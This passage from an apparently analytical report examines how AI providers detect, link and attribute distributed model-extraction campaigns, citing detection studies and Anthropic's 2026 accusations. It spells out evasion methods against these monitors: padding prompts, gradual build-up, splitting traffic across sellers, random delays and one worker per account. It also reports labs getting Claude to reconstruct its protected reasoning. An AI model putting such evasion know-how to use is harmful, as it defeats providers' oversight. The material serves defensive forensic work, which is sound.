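MMD is based on a similarity between two prompts, which is 1 if their lists are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart:

MMD² = (average similarity within the window) + (average similarity within the past batch) − 2 × (average similarity between the two)

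If all three averages are 0.5, the result is zero and the two batches look alike. If the average similarity between the batches falls to 0.4 and the other two averages stay at 0.5, the result is 0.2.

Liu and colleagues tested four families of attack, using 14 pairings of extraction prompts with ordinary ones. One family used medical questions, one put reading-comprehension questions in a template, and two used prompts generated from Wikipedia text. The detector flagged 0.3% of the windows of ordinary prompts and every window made up entirely of extraction prompts.

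The false-positive rate of 0.3% is much lower than the 5% the threshold allows. This is probably because each new window's score is an average over 20 comparisons, while the threshold comes from single comparisons, which vary more. When Liu and colleagues used only one comparison per window, the rate rose to 5.3%.

Mixing in ordinary prompts weakens the signal quadratically. If a fraction ρ of the window consists of extraction prompts, the true MMD² is ρ² times its value for pure extraction, which is a hundredth of that value at 10% and a four-hundredth at 5%. The detector caught all windows with 25% extraction prompts, 93.7% of those with 10%, and 59.0% of those with 5%. The 59.0% is an average over pairings, with rates ranging from 4% on two of them to 100% on two others.

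Large windows help because they reduce random noise. On five of the pairings, when 5% of the traffic was extraction, the detection rate was 74.4% with windows of 1,500 prompts and 1.2% with windows of 100. But a typical extraction account may not send 1,500 prompts. The three operations that Anthropic described in February 2026 generated more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts, an average of about 670 each. Pooling several accounts fills the window, but an alarm then doesn't show which account caused it.

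The detector fails badly if extraction prompts get into the collection of past traffic. When they made up 10% of the collection, the detector flagged 93.9% of innocent windows, because these no longer matched the collection. It flagged none of the windows that were 10% extraction prompts, since their mix was the same as the collection's. At 1% contamination, the false-positive rate hardly changed, but the detection rate for windows with 5% extraction prompts fell from 59.7% to 31.0%.

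The test conditions were also easier than those of a real service. In 13 of the 14 pairings, the ordinary traffic was a benchmark dataset for one task, such as judging film reviews. The other used medical conversations from WildChat, a public log of people's exchanges with ChatGPT. In every pairing, the past and the new innocent prompts were random samples of the same collection, so normal traffic could not change over time. Another researcher ran this kind of test on successive weeks of WildChat, with a threshold meant to give false alarms in 1% of weeks, and got them in 11.6%.

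### Groups of accounts with similar prompts

*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) examines what a developer can learn from prompts alone when payment and network records fail to link the accounts. Khilar treated each scrambled IP address in WildChat as an account. Each week, 50 colluding accounts replaced ordinary ones and together sent about 1,640 prompts, with no colluder sending more than a typical user did.

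Khilar's software summarises each account's prompts and compares them with the previous four weeks of traffic, so a popular topic doesn't make an account look unusual. It then finds accounts whose prompts differ from normal in the same way, and picks the smallest group that makes up half of the shared pattern. The group scores highly if its prompts concentrate on one topic without being near-copies, since ordinary groups tend to contain many near-copies. The software raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold set from previous weeks.

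The table shows how often each test caught a campaign, over 24 weeks.

| What the 50 accounts sent | Khilar's test | MMD test | Test of each account separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated maths problems | 93% | 60% | 1% or less |
| Generated programming tasks | 62% | 32% | 0% |
| Generated instructions on many subjects | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Real users' prompts on a narrow subject | 12% | 27% | 0% |
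| Real users' prompts chosen at random | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Nothing (false alarms) | 0.7% | 11.6% | 5.3% |

When the test raised an alarm, 94–100% of the accounts in the group were colluders, but the group contained only 12–31% of the campaign's 50 accounts, or about 6 to 15. Reviewers can start with this group, but its size greatly understates the extent of the campaign.

The high precision is also partly due to the large share of colluders in the experiment. They made up 14–50% of the accounts in each window, so naming accounts at random would have been right 14–50% of the time. When colluders made up 2.5% of accounts or less, Khilar found no detector that caught many of them without raising many false alarms.

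Khilar also found that the test detects a shared topic, whatever the reason for it. Companies often run standard sets of questions through a model to measure its ability before buying it. When Khilar simulated innocent groups of 3 or 10 accounts doing this with maths problems, the test raised an alarm in 79–80% of weeks, about as often as it did for extraction. An investigator has to ask such customers what they were doing, because their prompts don't show whether they were evaluating the model or extracting it.

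Suppose an innocent group that behaves exactly like the campaign turns up in 5% of weeks. Any test of this kind that catches the campaign with probability d will flag the innocent group with the same probability, so it will raise a false alarm in 0.05 × d of all weeks. To keep false alarms to 1% of weeks, d can be at most 0.01/0.05, or 20%. Improving the software can't raise this limit. The developer would need another kind of record in which the two groups differ.

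The extreme case is a relay that forwards real customers' requests and saves the answers. Ordinary people write its prompts, and Khilar argues that a test based only on prompts may never detect it. However, Khilar did not simulate a relay, and a real one may differ from an ordinary account, for example by mixing several people's conversations.

### What evasion costs

An attacker can mix extraction prompts with ordinary ones, choose prompts that resemble what users already ask, or build up the campaign slowly. Padding every account with an equal amount of ordinary text cut the detection rate of Khilar's first test from 85% to between 21% and 24%.

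Khilar then changed the software to select the group using only the direction in which each account departs from normal, and not the distance, because padding leaves the direction mostly unchanged. To avoid tuning the software to its test data, Khilar froze it and ran it once on 17 later weeks. It caught every unpadded maths campaign and 57% of the padded ones, with false alarms in 1.9% of weeks. The original test caught none of the padded campaigns in those weeks.

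Hiding an extraction campaign also uses up queries. For each type of campaign, Khilar trained a small student model (360 million weights) on 3,000 of the campaign's exchanges and tested it on school maths problems. Training on the undisguised campaign raised the student's score by 10.4 percentage points, and training on the half-padded one raised it by 7.6. The best of the campaigns that escaped every detector raised it by 4.4 points, 42% of the undisguised gain.

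A formula in the same study gives a theoretical limit. Let p be the share of ordinary prompts that concern the subject the attacker wants, n the number of prompts the attacker sends, and α the accepted chance of a false alarm. An ideal monitor that knew which accounts to watch would leave the attacker room for about

√(2p(1 − p) · n · ln(1/α))

useful prompts beyond the number that ordinary users would send. Maths made up 1.48% of WildChat prompts. Over 12 weeks at 1,640 prompts a week, n is 19,680, so ordinary use would include about 291 maths prompts, and with α at 1% the attacker could add only about 51. Doubling the length of the campaign would increase the extra number by only about 40%. Real monitors are far from ideal, so a real attacker could take more.

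These drawbacks may not deter a competitor that already has a capable model. A student that could already do the maths gained 9.8 points from 100 prompts and nothing more from 900, and disguised prompts worked just as well. The weaker student's gains are uncertain because each campaign had only two training runs and the test had only 400 problems. The campaigns' answers also came from existing datasets instead of a live model.

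### How precision depends on the size of the campaign

Suppose a service has 2,000,000 accounts and a detector that flags 20% of extraction accounts and 0.1% of innocent ones. We can compare a very large campaign of about 24,000 accounts, the combined total for the three operations Anthropic described, with a campaign of 240.

| | 24,000 extraction accounts | 240 extraction accounts |
|---|---|---|
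| Extraction accounts flagged | 4,800 | 48 |
| Innocent accounts flagged | 1,976 | 2,000 |
| Precision | 71% | 2% |

With the same detector, about seven in ten flagged accounts belong to the campaign when it is large, but fewer than one in 40 do when it is small. In either case, suspending every flagged account would cut off about 2,000 innocent customers and leave 80% of the campaign running.

Detection by content alone may not reach a false-positive rate of 0.1% per account. At the lower end of Khilar's precision, a flagged group with ten colluders contains about 0.6 innocent accounts on average. If there were 250 innocent accounts in the window, the false-positive rate would be about 0.26%. At that rate, precision for the large campaign would be just under half. Even this estimate is optimistic, because 24,000 accounts would be only 1.2% of the service, less than the share at which Khilar's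 detectors stopped being usable.

A second test helps most if it uses records other than the prompts, such as payment details or timing links between accounts. Investigators can then treat a flag based on prompts as a reason to check those records. The tutoring company will probably pay under its own name, although it may use several accounts.

### False alarms per request, per account or per window

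A published false-positive rate means little without its unit. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) cites a provider's reported rate of below 0.1% for its classifiers. Suppose the 2,000,000 accounts are all innocent and each sends 1,000 requests a month. A rate of 0.1% could then mean any of the following.

| Unit of the 0.1% rate | Tests in a month | False alarms in a month |
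|---|---|---|
| Account, tested once a month | 2 million | 2,000 |
| Window of 1,500 requests | 1.3 million | 1,300 |
| Single request | 2 billion | 2 million |

If the rate is per request and errors are independent, 63% of innocent accounts will have at least one flagged request by the end of the month. In practice errors cluster, because a customer whose prompts resemble extraction will be flagged repeatedly. If the test flagged every request from some accounts and none from the rest, only 2,000 accounts would be affected. An investigator therefore can't work out from a per-request rate alone how many innocent customers are under suspicion.

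Windows appear to produce the fewest alarms, at 1,300, but each alarm could put up to 1,500 customers under suspicion if a window pools traffic from many accounts.

The studies in this section measure false alarms in different units. *PRADA* counts them per chunk of 50 queries and had a rate of 0.6% at one threshold for traffic signs. A client who sends 6,000 queries fills 120 chunks, so if the errors were independent and spread evenly over clients, about half of such clients would set off at least one alarm. Khilar's rate of 1.9% is per week for the whole population, which means about one false alarm a year. Liu and colleagues' rate of 0.3% is per window of 1,500 prompts. A service with 100 million requests a day would fill about 67,000 windows and get about 200 false alarms daily, even if the rate stayed the same on real traffic.

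The risk of a false alarm also grows with repeated testing. An innocent account with a 0.1% risk each week has about a 5% risk over a year, again if the errors are independent.

### Storage, computation and changing traffic

At about 3 kilobytes per embedding, 100 million requests a day would add about 300 gigabytes a day, or 110 terabytes a year. A company of that size could afford this. Saving space by keeping only the embeddings would be a mistake, because an investigator could not read the prompts behind an alarm. The developer also could not switch to a better embedding model, because embeddings from different models aren't comparable and re-embedding the old prompts requires their text.

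The computation is also manageable. Liu and colleagues' software took 1.3 seconds per window, so 67,000 windows would take one such machine about 24 hours. The actual time is probably longer, because the experiment drew its windows repeatedly from a fixed pool of prompts. Khilar's test took about 0.2 seconds for a week of traffic from a few hundred accounts.

Changes in normal traffic are a bigger problem. People ask about different things during exams, after a product launch or when a new programming tool becomes popular. Khilar set thresholds on early weeks, aiming for 1% false alarms, but they triggered in 12% of later weeks that contained no campaign. A measure of how closely ordinary accounts' prompts moved together also rose, from 1.14 times the level expected by chance in the first period to 2.22 times in the second.

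Khilar's remedy is to recalculate the threshold from complete past weeks, comparing each with the weeks just before it. Shuffling individual accounts or prompts to simulate a normal week doesn't work, because it breaks up the innocent groups that cause false alarms.

But regular updates let a slowly growing campaign become part of what the software treats as normal. In the 17 later weeks, a gradual build-up cut the improved test's detection rate from 98% to 32% and the original's from 80% to 2%. Khilar advises developers to keep frozen copies of older traffic alongside the updated ones and to check how the threshold moves. Investigators can also use the frozen copies to check whether an account's prompts were already unusual before the campaign entered the baseline.

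### Traffic split between providers

A campaign that buys access from several sellers leaves only part of its traffic in each one's logs. If a campaign split 24,000 accounts equally among four sellers, each with 2,000,000 accounts and the same detector as before, each seller would flag 1,200 extraction accounts and about 1,994 innocent ones. Precision would fall from 71% to 38%.

Tests on pooled traffic also become less sensitive when a campaign splits its prompts between sellers. If a campaign that makes up 10% of one seller's traffic moves half of its prompts to another seller of the same size, its share at each is about 5%. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, detection fell from 93.7% at a 10% share to 59.0% at 5%.

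Combining the sellers' logs helps only if it lets an investigator do something new, such as recognise that accounts at different sellers sent parts of the same question list. Combining them would not by itself reverse the loss in either example. In the first, the campaign would still make up 0.3% of the four sellers' 8,000,000 accounts, so the precision would still be 38%. In the second, it would still make up only about 5% of the two sellers' combined traffic.

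## Linking accounts to one campaign and naming its operator

An investigator who has found suspicious accounts still has to show that they belong to one campaign and that a particular company runs it. Evidence that links the accounts may not help identify the company. If 300 accounts share a payment card and all send variations of one prompt, they are almost certainly connected, but the card may belong to a relay that sells access to anyone.

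This is a practical problem because laboratories share relays. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of the 16 million exchanges mentioned earlier. It described one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) adds that some of the accounts it attributes to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so anyone who assumed those accounts had a single operator would have blamed Alibaba for its competitors' traffic.

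### Evidence that accounts belong together

Anthropic cited identical traffic patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing as evidence linking DeepSeek's accounts. A shared payment method is good evidence of a common buyer, although criminals may sell one stolen card to several people. IP addresses are less reliable, because residential proxies send traffic through home internet connections and can make one campaign appear at thousands of addresses. Alibaba's accounts used such proxies.

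A distinctive prompt can link accounts that share neither a payment card nor an address. Anthropic published an approximation of one that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and give complete reasoning. One such prompt looks harmless, but variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts. Before relying on such a match, an investigator should search for the wording online, because unrelated customers may have copied the same public template.

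The coded references that Anthropic's API uses to protect the reasoning of its model, Claude, could also link accounts. The API returns a reference instead of the reasoning text, and looks up the text when the customer continues the conversation. Anthropic reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into full reasoning. If a reference issued to one account comes back through another, data must have passed between the accounts' users. Anthropic does not say whether it linked accounts this way.

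A campaign's response to a ban can also link two groups of accounts. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba's traffic quickly moved to a second pool. This would be strong evidence of a link if the same unusual prompt stopped in one pool and resumed in the other within hours, but Anthropic did not publish how long the move took or which features of the traffic matched.

Traffic volume is much less helpful. The figures in the September report work out to about 860 exchanges a day per account at Alibaba's peak and 1,100 for Zhipu, known outside China as Z.ai. In one Moonshot operation, 5,380 accounts sent almost 300,000 requests over ten days, or fewer than six a day each, which is less than many ordinary customers send.

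### Linking accounts by timing

Anthropic has not explained how it measures coordinated timing. Khilar developed a public method that uses only the time each request arrives and the time its answer finishes.

Each account has a key, a credential that the customer's software sends with every request. A campaign typically runs several workers, programs that each send a prompt, wait for the whole answer and then send another. A piece of code called the dispatcher chooses the key for each request.

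Suppose eight workers share 40 keys, and a single counter assigns each request the next key on the list, returning to key 1 after key 40. At most eight keys are busy at any moment, and they tend to be neighbours on the list. The provider's logs show activity moving through the list in order and then starting again, whatever the prompts contain.

The pattern of requests depends on how the dispatcher assigns keys. If each worker steps through the keys with its own counter, it usually sends a request on the next key after an answer on the current one ends. If the dispatcher picks keys at random, the order isn't fixed, but a worker's requests on different keys still don't overlap, because it uses only one key at a time.

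Khilar measures turn-taking with the occupancy ratio. Let Xᵢ be the number of requests in progress on key i, and N the total for all the keys. Then

R = Var(N) / Σ Var(Xᵢ)

where Var means the variance over time. If the keys are independent, their variances add up to the variance of the total, so R is 1. If they take turns, one key's rise cancels another's fall and R is lower. For workers that are each busy a fraction p of the time and choose randomly among M keys, R = (1 − p)/(1 − p/M). With workers busy 80% of the time and 40 keys, this is 0.2/0.98, or about 0.2.

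The software can also recover the order of the keys from the wave that a shared counter produces. Forty keys can be arranged in a ring in about 10⁴⁶ ways, ignoring direction and starting point. If investigators later found the same order in a configuration file on a suspect's computer, they could rule out coincidence, and the timing evidence would help identify the operator as well as link the accounts.

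#### Finding the rest of a campaign from a few accounts

The main forensic use starts with a seed, a few accounts that some other test has already flagged. Khilar's earlier test of prompt content, for example, named only 12–31% of a campaign's accounts. Timing can then rank the others:

1. The software gives every other active account three scores. One is high if the account is busy when the seed is idle, another if it is busy at the same moments as the seed. The third counts hand-offs, in which a request starts on one account within a second of an answer ending on the other.
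2. It hides each seed account in turn and checks which score ranks the hidden one highest.
3. It uses that score to rank all the remaining accounts.

Khilar reports the results as AUC, the probability that a random account from the campaign ranks above a random unrelated one. Random ranking would score 0.5 and perfect ranking would score 1. The table gives results from a live test with 742 keys, starting from 20% of each pool and using 20 minutes of traffic. Some rows have a range because Khilar ran the test with two ways of dividing requests between the provider's servers.

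| How the pool chose keys | AUC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.92–0.95 |
| At random, by a legitimate company | 1.00 |
| By a code computed from the task | 0.94 |
| Two keys at once, keeping the first answer | 0.98 |
| Next key after the provider refuses a request | 0.79–0.81 |
| Same key for up to 60 seconds | 0.64–0.74 |
| One shared counter | 0.72 |

The shared counter does poorly because only neighbouring keys are busy at the same time, so a small seed gives little information about keys on the other side of the ring. Software agents that keep one key for a whole task scored 0.5 in an earlier test.

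A high AUC can still leave an investigator with many innocent accounts. At an AUC of 0.97, an average of 3% of the unrelated accounts rank above a campaign account. That is about 20 accounts out of 700, but 60,000 out of 2,000,000. A few badly ranked campaign accounts may be responsible for much of that average. In a test with 703 keys, Khilar took as many top-ranked keys as the campaign contained, and 72% of those keys belonged to the campaign when the dispatcher chose at random. An investigator at a large provider would have to narrow the search first, perhaps to accounts that use the same model during the same hours.

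#### Production traffic

Khilar next used three one-hour samples from Chutes, a public platform that runs language models and has released a year of anonymised request times. Khilar used one sample for development, then finalised the software and wrote down predictions before opening the other two. Since nobody had identified any campaigns in the traffic, Khilar simulated 11 pools using answer times from the same hour and added them to the real accounts.

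The ranking worked about as well as before. For the four kinds of pool with the highest scores in the table above, a 20% seed gave an AUC of 0.94–1.00 among 1,611 to 3,069 real accounts. The classifier identified the dispatcher correctly for 10 of the 11 pools in every hour. It left at least 96% of random groups of accounts unflagged.

The software also found real accounts that shared a dispatcher. In one hour, 46 accounts each completed between 183 and 191 requests, almost all to the same model. Random assignment would have produced a chi-squared statistic (a measure of how unevenly the requests were spread across accounts) of about 45, but the observed value was 0.89. The obvious explanation is a counter that assigned requests to the accounts in turn. Khilar designed a later search after seeing the results, and it found a similar group of 56 accounts in another hour. Nobody outside the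 platform can tell whether either group was doing anything wrong.

Of the 68 predictions that Khilar recorded across all the experiments, 52 held. The most important failure on production traffic was blind search, which looks for a rotating group without a seed. It missed the simulated shared-counter pool in both held-out hours. Chance correlations between real accounts were stronger than in the simulations, so the search needed more data than predicted. Khilar's estimate of the time needed is

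T = κ² · N · τ / θ²

where N is the number of accounts, τ is how long an account's activity stays correlated with itself, θ is the strength of the wave, and κ is a correction for how much real accounts differ from each other. Khilar had to raise κ from 1.9 to 3.2, which made the required time 2.8 times longer. For the 46-account group, τ was 5.3 seconds and θ was 6.80, so a search among 3,014 accounts should take 59 minutes. The software found the group at 60. Among 100,000 accounts, the same formula gives about 33 hours.

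A fixed alarm threshold was also unreliable on held-out traffic. Khilar had predicted that at most 1% of random groups would trigger the ring or successor test, but in one of the held-out hours, 4% of groups of busy accounts did. As with Khilar's content test, a provider would have to set the threshold from its own past traffic.

#### Why an honest company looks the same

The test pools included a legitimate company that used four workers to spread one queue of work across ten of its own keys. The classifier gave it the same label as an extraction campaign that chose keys at random. Both used the same kind of software, and timestamps don't show why someone runs it. As the table shows, the company's keys were even easier to find from a seed than the campaign's.

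If honest pools of apparently unrelated accounts outnumber campaigns ten to one, and a blind search finds all of both, only about one in 11 of the groups it finds will be a campaign. Starting from accounts already flagged for extraction avoids much of this problem. But if the first account flagged belongs to an innocent company, the ranking will also lead to the company's other accounts, and the investigator may mistake the larger group for stronger evidence.

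#### Testing a link by delaying answers

A provider can test a suspected link between accounts by secretly choosing at random whether to delay the end of each answer by 150 milliseconds. If the same worker then sends its next request through a different account, a delay in the answer will also make that request late. Because the server chose the delays at random, the investigator can reshuffle those choices thousands of times and count how often chance produces an effect as large as the real one.

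In Khilar's tests, this method linked separate halves of most pools whose workers changed keys after every request. In each of two runs, none of the 50 groups of ordinary users gave a p-value below 0.01. The attacker can defeat the test by adding a random wait of up to two seconds before each request, and may also notice the server's delay unless the server spreads it over the whole answer.

Khilar found that random waits did not hide a shared counter from the wave test, even at 30 seconds. An attacker can hide by giving each worker its own account, because no timing test can then distinguish the traffic from that of unrelated customers running long jobs. This barely slows the attacker when the provider's limits per account are loose. When limits are tight and the attacker can run only a few workers, the best evasion keeps 55–61% of the original speed. Khilar is one independent researcher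 who wrote every campaign used in the tests, so the method still needs a trial on a campaign that a provider has identified by other means.

### From a campaign to a company

The table lists the evidence, or the behaviour, that Anthropic described for each company in its two public reports of 2026.

| Company | Report | Exchanges | Evidence or behaviour described |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | Over 150,000 | Shared payment methods and timing; metadata traced to specific researchers |
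| Moonshot | February | Over 3.4 million | Metadata matching public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | February | Over 13 million | Metadata and infrastructure; timing matched its public product plans |
| Alibaba | September | Over 151 million, May–July | A fixed prompt in each request; move to a second pool after a ban |
| Moonshot | September | Over 23 million, May–July | Requests from its own customers forwarded to Claude |
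| DeepSeek | September | Over 12.1 million, 14 days in July | Requests from its own customers forwarded to Claude |
| Zhipu | September | Over 3.4 million, 17 days in June–July | Captured reasoning sent back to Claude for cleaning |
| Xiaomi | September | Over 400,000, 20 days in March–April | Its users' conversations replayed through Claude |
| SenseTime | September | None given | Claude used to write its distillation software; transcripts bought from vendors |
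| MiniMax | September | None given | A shell company selling access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models |

Anthropic also said in February that it had correlated IP addresses for the campaigns and that, in some cases, industry partners had seen the same operators on their own platforms. It claims high confidence in the attributions but has not published the addresses, payment records or metadata, named the partners, or said how often its methods name the wrong company.

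Anthropic has not said what kind of metadata this was, so outsiders can't judge how strong the evidence is. Anyone could have typed a senior Moonshot engineer's name into an account form, but a login from a company-managed device would be much harder to fake.

Even genuine staff metadata may not prove that the company organised anything. If 100 DeepSeek engineers bought Claude through a relay for their own programming and each sent 50 requests a day, they would produce 150,000 exchanges in a month, the size of the DeepSeek campaign in the February report. The content of the prompts is better evidence of distillation. Anthropic says the accounts had Claude grade answers against a rubric and write out the reasoning behind finished responses, both of which produce training material.

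Product timing adds only a little evidence about who ran a campaign. Suppose ten laboratories are equally likely to be behind a campaign and each releases a major model every four months. A campaign that ends in the month before one laboratory's release is consistent with that laboratory being the operator, but one in four campaigns would match its schedule by chance. The match raises the probability that the laboratory ran the campaign from 10% to about 31%. Anthropic also reports that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. A relay's ordinary customers might also switch that quickly because they want the newest model.

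Forwarded customer requests would be the most convincing evidence against a company. An engineer acting alone can buy access to Claude, but only someone who controls Moonshot's servers can send its customers' questions to Claude and return the answers under the name of Kimi, Moonshot's own model. Anthropic describes users who gave Kimi internal company code without knowing that it went to Claude. An outside investigator could check the claim by sending Kimi a request containing a long random string and asking Anthropic to search its logs for that string. If the logs showed that the string reached Claude seconds after the investigator sent it, another explanation would be unlikely. Anthropic does not report trying this.

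Some details in the September report concern events on the companies' own systems. Anthropic describes how DeepSeek checked incoming requests for certain strings to decide which customers' requests to forward, but doesn't explain how it knows this. One possible source is the companies' use of Claude as a programming assistant, since SenseTime used it to write distillation software and Alibaba used it to develop internal systems for building models. Private source code in a request is very good evidence of where the author works, if Anthropic can show it to an independent examiner.

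The new claim about MiniMax is weaker. The shell company sells access only to American models, not MiniMax's own, and Anthropic argues that it therefore probably exists to harvest exchanges. But customers in China can buy Chinese models directly and need a relay mainly for American ones, so an ordinary relay might offer the same selection. Anthropic doesn't say how it connected the shell company to MiniMax.

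The SenseTime case is difficult for a different reason. If a laboratory buys transcripts from a vendor, even perfect account records will lead only to the vendor. The investigator then needs evidence of the sale and of whether the buyer knew where the transcripts came from.

These attributions can be graded by what the evidence establishes:

| Grade | What the investigator has shown | Evidence that could show it |
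|---|---|---|
| 1 | The accounts share software or a seller | Timing, payment methods, IP addresses |
| 2 | One customer sent a particular set of requests | A distinctive prompt, or one job continued across accounts |
| 3 | That customer works for the company | Reliable staff metadata, private source code |
| 4 | The company carried out or approved the campaign | Use of its production servers, internal messages, testimony |

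Anthropic's claims are mostly of the third or fourth grade, but outsiders cannot independently establish even the first from the records available to them. Anthropic may well be right, and it holds far more evidence than it has published. It has a reason to withhold some of that evidence, because publishing the signals that exposed a campaign would help the next operator avoid detection. A court or regulator could inspect the records in confidence.

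### The two counts for Alibaba

Anthropic has given very different figures for Alibaba's alleged extraction of Claude's capabilities. In a letter of 10 June to two US senators, it gave a figure of more than 28.8 million exchanges through nearly 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Business Today's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of largest ever attempt to extract Claude AI capabilities* (2026). The figure in the September report is over 151 million exchanges between May and July.

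The different dates could explain the whole increase only if traffic stayed very high. The September count includes 56 days after the June count ended. Traffic over those days would have to average 2.2 to 2.7 million exchanges a day, depending on how much of the earlier traffic fell in May and early June. That is roughly 73–90% of the reported peak of nearly 3 million, sustained for eight weeks. The average in the period covered by the letter was 640,000 a day.

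If traffic averaged half the peak instead, those eight weeks would account for about 84 million exchanges, leaving 67 million between 1 May and 5 June. That is more than twice the count in the letter, which covered a longer period. Anthropic would then have attributed to Alibaba some traffic that it had left out in June, because it had either found more accounts or changed its rule for grouping them. Some regrouping seems likely, but Anthropic hasn't published the daily figures that would show whether it happened.

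The account numbers measure different things. The "more than 3,500" accounts in the September report produced the peak daily traffic, not all 151 million exchanges, while the 25,000 in the letter is a total for 45 days. The figures could be compatible, because a campaign that runs 3,500 accounts at a time and loses each one after a week would use 22,500 in 45 days. The September report doesn't give the total number of accounts for the three months, so nobody can calculate the average number of exchanges per account.

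### What the October figures measure

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) cites early evidence that new safeguards had cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* quotes a more exact measure, that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. The reduction therefore applies to Claude's reasoning, not the number of exchanges, and a distiller can still train a model on ordinary answers.

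Anthropic's safeguards control how reasoning data moves between accounts, block suspected extraction with a two-stage classifier, and restrict persistent offenders, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours. Fast bans limit how much data is extracted but leave a shorter record for linking accounts. In Khilar's tests, ten minutes of traffic was often enough to rank the rest of a pool of accounts, so a provider could rank them before closing the first ones.

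The false-positive rate of below 0.1% mentioned earlier also comes from Anthropic. According to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*, it refers to legitimate requests that the filters block. It does not measure the share of banned accounts that were innocent or how often Anthropic names the wrong company.

The fall in harvesting is hard to check because Anthropic measures it with its own detection methods, so any attack they miss would count as no extraction. CNN Chile reports that extraction was too small to measure on some days, and that Anthropic had not yet seen a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to evade the new defences. The measured fall is good evidence that the known techniques stopped working on Claude, but the operators may have found other techniques or moved to other providers.

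### The joint advisory

In their September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI make broader accusations than Anthropic does. They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling models from several American companies, and judge that the Chinese government was likely aware of this. The advisory's entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot list the models and abilities the companies allegedly copied but give no accounts, addresses or payment records.

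The advisory's entry on DeepSeek has a serious problem with dates. It lists 12 American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. At least eight of them came out after DeepSeek had released both V3 (December 2024) and R1 (January 2025), including Claude 3.7 in February 2025 and Grok 4 in July. Three of the eight (GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) came out in August and September 2025, after the period in which the advisory says the distillation took place.

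DeepSeek couldn't have trained the original R1 on answers from models that did not yet exist. The agencies may have meant later versions, since DeepSeek kept the V3 name for updates such as V3.1 in August 2025 and V3.2 in December. That would make much of the list possible, but it would not fit the stated dates. Despite the error, DeepSeek could have distilled GPT-4 or GPT-4o, since both were available in time. But a reader can't use the list as evidence of which model contributed to which.

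The Moonshot entry includes GPT-oss-20b, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download. Training on its answers requires no API account, so its presence on the list is not evidence of fraudulent access.

The same entry states that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Anthropic's September report does not clearly support this. It mentions only one distillation case involving Fable or Mythos models, and the only attempt on Fable it describes is one that Zhipu abandoned. The agencies may have other sources, or Moonshot may have bought transcripts from a reseller.

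The advisory and Anthropic's reports agree on five companies, but this is independent confirmation only if the agencies gathered their own evidence. The agencies may have relied partly on what the American companies told them. If both accusations are based on the same logs, any mistake in those logs would affect both.

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend comparing records across model providers, cloud platforms and resellers. They also advise looking for subscriptions with far more traffic than one person could generate and for new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance. These checks are useful for finding a first suspicious account from which to trace others, but a shared office subscription could show the same signs.

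### Replies and the accusers' interests

Eastland reported in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model* that Alibaba had no comment on the June letter. The Straits Times reported that Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the October accusations. Neither company's silence is an admission. A company may stay silent on its lawyers' advice, or because it can't answer an accusation without seeing the logs.

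Anthropic has a commercial interest in restricting its competitors, and it has used the accusations to argue for government action. In February it wrote that distillation attacks strengthen the case for export controls on advanced chips. In the June letter, sent to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee before a hearing on AI, it asked for limits on access to American computing infrastructure and penalties for those involved (Avcioglu, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of illicitly accessing Claude AI model*). Eastland describes a proposed amendment to a defence bill that would blacklist or sanction Chinese firms found to have improperly used American models' output for training.

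The export-control argument also relies on Anthropic's claim, which API logs can't prove, that the Chinese laboratories' progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models.

Anthropic says it has given up significant revenue by blocking these customers, which it would be unlikely to do if it thought they were ordinary users. But it can block a relay without knowing who is behind it, so the lost revenue is better evidence of abuse than of any named laboratory's involvement. Because the companies named could face penalties, there is a strong case for letting an independent examiner see the underlying records.

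The legal research group LawAI thinks distillation, as the laboratories describe it, is very unlikely to support a trade-secret claim under current law. It also objects to calling every breach of a provider's terms "theft", because the word would then have no clear limit. It thinks the more serious legal question is whether the operators used false identities or misrepresented credentials to get around access limits. Account and payment records are directly relevant to that question.

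## Showing that a suspect model was trained on another model's outputs

Account records can't show that a competitor trained a model on the answers it collected, so the investigator has to test the competitor's model (the suspect). The null hypothesis is that the competitor trained the suspect without using the outputs of the victim's model (the teacher). The investigator measures some kind of resemblance between the two models and converts it into a p-value, which is the probability of a resemblance at least that strong if the null hypothesis is true.

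A p-value of 0.001 means that about one innocent model in 1,000 would produce evidence at least this strong, not that the suspect has one chance in 1,000 of being innocent. A provider that tests 200 innocent models and accuses any with a p-value below 0.01 should expect two false accusations. Dividing the threshold by the number of models tested, which gives 0.00005 here, keeps the risk of making any false accusations at about 1%.

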